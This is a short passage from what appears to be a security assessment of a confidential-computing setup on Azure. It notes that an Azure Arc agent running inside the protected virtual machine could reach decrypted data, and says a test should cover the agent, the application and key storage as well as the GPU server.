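Azure Arc could provide another way to access the data, depending on where its agent runs. If the agent runs inside the protected virtual machine, it could have access to the decrypted data, as could any program installed through it from Azure, whereas an agent running outside could read only encrypted memory. A test of the Azure plan would therefore need to cover the agent, the application and the key storage as well as the GPU server.
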